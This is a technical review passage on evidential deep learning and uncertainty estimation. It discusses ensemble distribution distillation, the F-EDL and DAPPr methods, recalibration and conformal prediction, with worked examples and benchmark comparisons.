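Ordinary distillation trains one network to copy only the average prediction of an ensemble, which loses the disagreement between its members. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, copy the disagreement as well:

1. Train M ordinary classifiers from different random starting weights.
2. Run every training input through all of them and store the M sets of class probabilities.
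3. Train one new network, called the student, to output the Dirichlet distribution that best fits the stored probabilities for each input.

The loss in the third step is the negative log-likelihood of the stored probabilities:

loss = −(1/M) × sum over networks of log Dir(probabilities from network m; alpha)

If five networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the best-fitting Beta distribution is about Beta(24, 6), with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If more training data brought the predictions to 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the best fit would be about Beta(640, 160), with a standard deviation of 0.014. The target strength therefore depends on how closely the networks agree, whereas in the usual losses it is set by lambda.

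*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) points out that this fit assumes the networks' predictions for an input are independent draws from one Dirichlet distribution. That assumption may not hold for real predictions. If half of the networks predict 0.3 and half predict 0.6, no Beta distribution has peaks at both values. Malinin and colleagues themselves warn that the Dirichlet may be too limited to capture an ensemble's behaviour.

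Malinin and colleagues also had to help the student start learning. An ensemble is nearly certain about most of its training images, so its predictions lie in the corners of the space of class probabilities, while an untrained student's distribution lies in the middle. They brought the two closer together by dividing the raw scores of both by a number above 1, called a temperature, which they lowered to 1 as training proceeded. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, their students came close to the ensemble's accuracy, and detected errors and unfamiliar inputs better than a single ordinary network or a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction.

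*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) applies the same idea to regression. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a precision (the inverse of the variance), and the student fits a normal-Wishart distribution, a relative of the NIG distribution, to these pairs. This removes the ambiguity between nu and beta because the pairs show the predicted noise separately from the spread of the means, whereas a single outcome gives information only about the total width.

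### Distillation with thousands of classes

The Dirichlet likelihood works badly when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced the problem to the gradient for each raw score:

gradient for z_k = alpha_k × [ψ(alpha_k) − ψ(S) − average of log p_k over the networks]

In a problem with 1,000 classes, a student might start with every alpha_k equal to 1 while the ensemble gives 99.99% probability to one class and splits the rest equally among the others. The gradient is then about 7.5 in size for the favoured class and about 8.6 for each of the other 999, so training concentrates on reproducing tiny probabilities for classes that hardly matter. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient is about 1 for the favoured class and 0.001 for each of the others.

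Their remedy is to summarize the ensemble first. They compute its mean prediction m_k and a single strength, and use the resulting "proxy" Dirichlet distribution as the target:

strength = (K − 1) / (2 × disagreement)

target alpha_k = m_k × strength + 1

Disagreement here is the average KL divergence from the mean prediction to each network's prediction. For the first five predictions in the two-class example, it is about 0.017, which gives a target of about (24.2, 6.8), close to the direct fit. The student minimizes the reverse KL divergence to this target, because the forward divergence has the same gradient problem as the likelihood.

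Ryabinin and colleagues tested the proxy target on ImageNet (1,000 classes) and English–German translation (40,000 classes). Training with the original likelihood or the forward divergence did not begin to converge on these tasks. Students trained with the proxy target outperformed single models trained from scratch, and their uncertainty estimates were competitive with the ensemble's.

### Ensemble, dropout and bootstrap sources

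A student can only reproduce the kind of disagreement in its source. Disagreement between networks with different random starts reflects how much the result depends on the optimizer. Dropout requires only one trained network, but its spread depends on the dropout rate. Shen and colleagues propose a third source, which they call the bootstrap. They train each network on a different random subset of the data, so the disagreement also reflects which examples happened to be in the training set. This is a practical approximation to the reference distribution, which requires fresh training sets.

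Shen and colleagues describe drawing examples without replacement, whereas a standard bootstrap draws them with replacement. They also give the subsets the same size as the full dataset, which must be a slip, since every subset would then be identical. The true size matters because it determines how much the subsets' results vary. A simple average varies as much across subsets containing half of the examples as it does across fresh datasets of the full size, but across subsets containing 80% of them it has only a quarter of that variance.

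The table gives the AUROC of mutual information for detecting unfamiliar images with networks trained on CIFAR-10. It includes belief matching, which uses no distillation, for comparison.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| Dropout distillation | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.972 | 0.944 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
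| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |

Bootstrap distillation was the best of the three sources on every set, but its average was only half a percentage point above belief matching's. Dropout was the weakest source. When trained on CIFAR-100, its student had an AUROC of 0.316 on corrupted images, meaning it usually assigned them less uncertainty than clean ones.

More importantly, as Shen and colleagues added training data, the mutual information of the bootstrap student fell steadily towards zero, while that of the other evidential methods hardly changed. Epistemic uncertainty should, by definition, fall as data is added. The student's does so because the networks it imitates agree more when trained on larger samples, which narrows the distribution it learns.

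The spread can fall when it should and still be the wrong size. Shen and colleagues leave a mathematical analysis for large networks to future work. If all the source networks make the same systematic error, the student will also be confidently wrong, as Jiménez and colleagues' work on bias implies. The original procedure trains the student on the networks' predictions for training inputs only, so the student's spread on unfamiliar inputs still depends on how it generalizes.

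Distillation requires most of its computation during training. Shen and colleagues tried 5 to 100 bootstrap networks and found that detection improved as the number grew, especially on CIFAR-100. Using 100 means training all of them and then the student. The finished student needs only one forward pass per prediction, although Yoon and Kim object that distillation methods typically need several. The faster prediction justifies the extra training for a model that will make millions of predictions, but much less so for one that its owners retrain every week.

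### Reweighting and relaxing the evidential loss

Other repairs keep a single network and change its loss. The theoretical objections still apply if the loss for each example depends only on the network's output and that example's label. A sufficiently flexible network's best output for an input then depends on the proportion of each label there, not on the number of examples. A new formula may change that best output, but it cannot make the spread track the amount of data.

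I-EDL, introduced in 2023, weights each class's part of the squared error by its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the Dirichlet distribution changes with a parameter. The weight is about 1.64 for a class with no evidence and about 0.025 for one with 40 units, so classes with little evidence have more influence on training. Shen and colleagues note that their unified objective does not cover this loss, so their exact formula for the target does not apply to it. The quick check still applies, because the weights are calculated from the output and do not include the number of examples.

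R-EDL, from 2024, makes the prior weight W adjustable and removes the variance term from the loss. Its revision, Re-EDL, also removes the KL penalty. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* argues that the method's only essential part is how it computes probabilities, (e_k + W/K)/S. This adds a constant to each class's evidence and uses a function that grows more slowly than the exponential, so it preserves more of the information in the size of the raw scores than softmax does.

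The simplification makes Re-EDL's loss depend only on the mean prediction. For an input whose labels are 70% one class and 30% another, with W = 2, evidence of (6, 2) and evidence of (699, 299) both give a mean of 0.7 and therefore the same loss. The vacuity is 0.2 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. The loss thus sets no target for the strength, fixed or otherwise. Re-EDL's vacuity may still rank inputs well, but its size is determined by the initialization, the architecture and the length of training.

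### A distribution with several peaks

F-EDL, the method of Yoon and Kim, replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a "flexible Dirichlet". The network has three outputs: the usual parameters alpha_k, a set of class weights q_k that add up to one, and a positive number tau. Together they define a mixture of K Dirichlet distributions. Component k has weight q_k and has tau added to its parameter for class k. The predicted probability is

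p_k = (alpha_k + tau × q_k) / (S + tau)

This is a weighted average of an evidential prediction and a softmax prediction, with input-dependent weights. When q_k = alpha_k/S and tau = 1, the mixture reduces to an ordinary Dirichlet distribution.

With two classes, alpha = (2, 2), equal class weights and tau = 16, the distribution is an equal mixture of Beta(18, 2) and Beta(2, 18), with peaks near 0.94 and 0.06. The ordinary Beta distribution with the same mean and total strength is Beta(10, 10), which has a single peak at 0.5. The variance is 0.164 for the mixture and 0.012 for Beta(10, 10).

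Yoon and Kim show a digit that looks like both a 7 and a 9, for which F-EDL predicts a distribution with a separate peak for each class. They interpret this as a better account of the ambiguity. But two peaks mean that the digit is either almost certainly a 7 or almost certainly a 9 and the network does not know which, so they represent epistemic uncertainty. If similar training images are labeled 7 or 9 with equal probability, the correct distribution has one narrow peak at even odds.

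In Yoon and Kim's experiment with 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, F-EDL's average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. Accuracy also rose, so a score that only followed the error rate would have fallen too. The loss does not explain the fall in uncertainty, because complete certainty at the true class probabilities minimizes both of its terms, the expected squared error and the Brier score of the class weights. It has no KL penalty, so the theoretical result for unpenalized losses applies whatever the size of the training set. F-EDL limits the evidence indirectly through spectral normalization, which restricts how quickly a network's outputs can change with its inputs. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the method still relies on external regularization to control epistemic uncertainty.

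### Possibility in place of probability

In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026) propose DAPPr, a method that replaces second-order probability with possibility theory. This theory gives each hypothesis a value between 0 and 1 for how possible it remains given the evidence. The largest value must be 1, but the values need not add up to a fixed total. Complete ignorance is represented by giving every hypothesis a possibility of 1, whereas a flat distribution over an unknown probability p still implies that p is below 0.3 with probability 0.3.

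A Dirichlet possibility function has the same parameters as a Dirichlet distribution:

possibility of p = S^S × product of (p_k / alpha_k)^alpha_k

The possibility function equals 1 when each class probability is alpha_k/S and decreases away from that point. A probability of 0.6 for the first class has a possibility of 0.40 with parameters (8, 2) and practically zero with (800, 200).

The derivation starts by giving each weight setting of an ordinary network a possibility, which is higher the lower its total training loss. A prediction for an input has the same possibility as the best weight setting that produces it. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Ni and colleagues assume that such a network can change its prediction for one training example without affecting its fit to the others. The possibility of a prediction for that example then reduces to p_c, the probability the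 prediction gives to the example's label.

They tested the assumption by forcing a CIFAR-100 network to fit arbitrary labels for single images. The total loss on the other images changed by about 0.25, out of about 320. Because plausibility is the exponential of the negative loss, it is more relevant to compare the change with 1, but it is still modest by that standard.

The approximation removes every other training example from the target, leaving the possibility function for a single observation whether the dataset has 500 images or 50,000. The test does not detect this problem. The loss also fails to penalize excess certainty, because it uses the largest ratio of the output's possibility to the target's, which is at its minimum whenever the output is no higher than the target anywhere. An output equivalent to 1,000 observations of the correct class meets that condition, as does one equivalent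 to a single observation.

Ni and colleagues recognize that the evidence could grow without limit, so they add a penalty equal to lambda times the sum of the squared parameters for the wrong classes. Like the original KL penalty, it exempts the true class. Lambda ranges from 0.00001 on MNIST to 0.005 on CIFAR-100. For a network trained on 200 bird species, removing the penalty reduced the average AUPR for detecting unfamiliar images from 72.2 to 53.7.

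DAPPr's uncertainty also fell steadily as Ni and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-100 training set, while the original method's uncertainty sometimes rose. As with F-EDL, the target contains no sample size, so this improvement must come from how the trained network generalizes. DAPPr's final score is K/S, the formula for vacuity.

### How much the scores improve

Ni and colleagues compared DAPPr with the results Yoon and Kim had published for the evidential variants. The detection columns give AUPR multiplied by 100, with familiar images as the positive class. Random scoring would give about 28 for house numbers and 50 for Tiny ImageNet.

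| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential network | 83.6 | 79.1 | 45.9 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| I-EDL | 89.2 | 83.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| R-EDL | 90.1 | 85.0 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 69.8 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 91.2 | 69.4 | 75.4 | 80.6 |
| DAPPr | 92.0 | 91.7 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
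| Ensemble of ten | 93.8 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

With a single network, F-EDL scored higher than the ensemble in all three detection columns, though only slightly when trained on CIFAR-100. DAPPr scored higher than the ensemble when trained on CIFAR-10 but slightly lower when trained on CIFAR-100. Both were less accurate than the ensemble. The gains over the original method are harder to interpret because that baseline was weak. It reached only 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.9% in Shen and colleagues' tests. The known training failure on examples without evidence could explain much of the shortfall.

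An ablation by Yoon and Kim suggests that the new distribution accounts for only part of F-EDL's advantage. On Dirty-MNIST, with clothing as the unfamiliar images, the original network had an AUPR of 92.2 and F-EDL had 99.8. F-EDL still reached 97.9 when q_k and tau were fixed so that it output an ordinary Dirichlet distribution. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from other changes, such as the loss, the exponential function and spectral normalization.

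The improvements also vary with the data. Yoon and Kim trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the rarest class had 1% as many images as the most common one. R-EDL was far more accurate than the original network (63% compared with 43%) but slightly worse at detecting house numbers (48.7 compared with 52.0). When the rarest class had 10% as many images, R-EDL scored 60.6 on detection and the original network scored 72.2.

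Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, to answer multiple-choice science questions. DAPPr reduced the expected calibration error from 11.3% with ordinary training to 3.1%, although another evidential method, IB-EDL, reached 2.3%. DAPPr separated these questions from an easier set of school science questions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary training. The model may well answer many of the easier questions correctly, so this result is better evidence that DAPPr can detect a different dataset than that it can detect questions the model can't answer.

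### Rescaling a finished network

Recalibration uses held-out examples to adjust a trained network's outputs without changing the network itself. The most common method for classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one number T, chosen to minimize the log loss on the held-out labels. The predicted class stays the same, and a T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

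In an evidential network with alpha_k = exp(z_k), the temperature T changes both the mean and the strength of the Dirichlet distribution, but the held-out labels provide information only about the mean. Suppose one network outputs the parameters (100, 10) for an input and another outputs (1,000, 100). Both give the first class a probability of 0.91. With T = 2, the parameters become about (10, 3.2) and (32, 10), and both networks predict 0.76. If 0.76 is the correct probability, both are calibrated, but their vacuities are 0.15 and 0.05, and we can't tell from the labels which vacuity is right.

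Setting the strength would require a different kind of data, such as the predictions of several retrained networks. Even then, a single scaling factor could correct only the average spread. It could not separate common inputs from rare ones if the network assigns both the same strength.

For regression, the usual correction multiplies every predicted variance by

s = average of (y − gamma)² / predicted variance

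over the held-out cases. If s is 4, the intervals have to be twice as wide. This repairs intervals that are all too narrow by the same factor, but not intervals whose relative widths are wrong. It can also leave the intervals at some levels too wide, as it did for the ensemble on liquid water.

Multiplying the total variance by s scales the aleatoric and epistemic parts equally, so their proportions stay the same. Rescaling only the epistemic part to match the squared errors is worse, because it counts noise as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the epistemic variance is correctly estimated at 0.04. The squared errors average 1.04, so the correction multiplies the epistemic variance by 26.

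### Conformal prediction with evidential scores

Conformal prediction turns a network's outputs into sets of answers with guaranteed coverage. The user chooses a score that is high when a label fits the network's output badly, such as 1 − alpha_k/S. To get 90% coverage with 999 held-out cases, the user scores the true label in each case and takes the 900th smallest score as the cutoff. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score does not exceed the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85 and the network predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set contains the first two classes.

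The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new case and the held-out cases is equally likely. The set then contains the true label at least 90% of the time, on average over new cases and possible held-out samples, even if the network is inaccurate or miscalibrated.

Average coverage can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new X-rays show common conditions and 100 show rare ones. If the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the common cases and 45 of the rare ones, overall coverage is 90%, but it is 95% for the common conditions and 45% for the rare ones. A doctor looking at a rare case has no warning of this. A separate cutoff for each group would help only if the user could identify the group in advance and had enough held-out cases from it.

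The guarantee also does not measure the quality of the evidential score, because it holds for any score. Vacuity is an extreme example because it is the same for every candidate label, so a set based on vacuity alone contains either all the classes or none. About 90% of inputs would get all the classes, and the 10% with the highest vacuity would get an empty set. These sets would have the promised coverage but would not help identify the correct class.

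Evidential spread can be more helpful as a scale for the error. In regression, dividing |y − gamma| by the predicted standard deviation produces intervals that widen as the predicted uncertainty grows. Coverage becomes more even, and the intervals can be narrower on average, if the spread ranks cases well. With a poor ranking, the overall coverage guarantee still holds, but some intervals will be far too narrow.

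Exchangeability fails when new inputs come from a different source than the held-out cases, which is when a measure of ignorance would be most useful. For example, if an animal classifier is given a picture of a house number, no set of animal names can contain the right answer.
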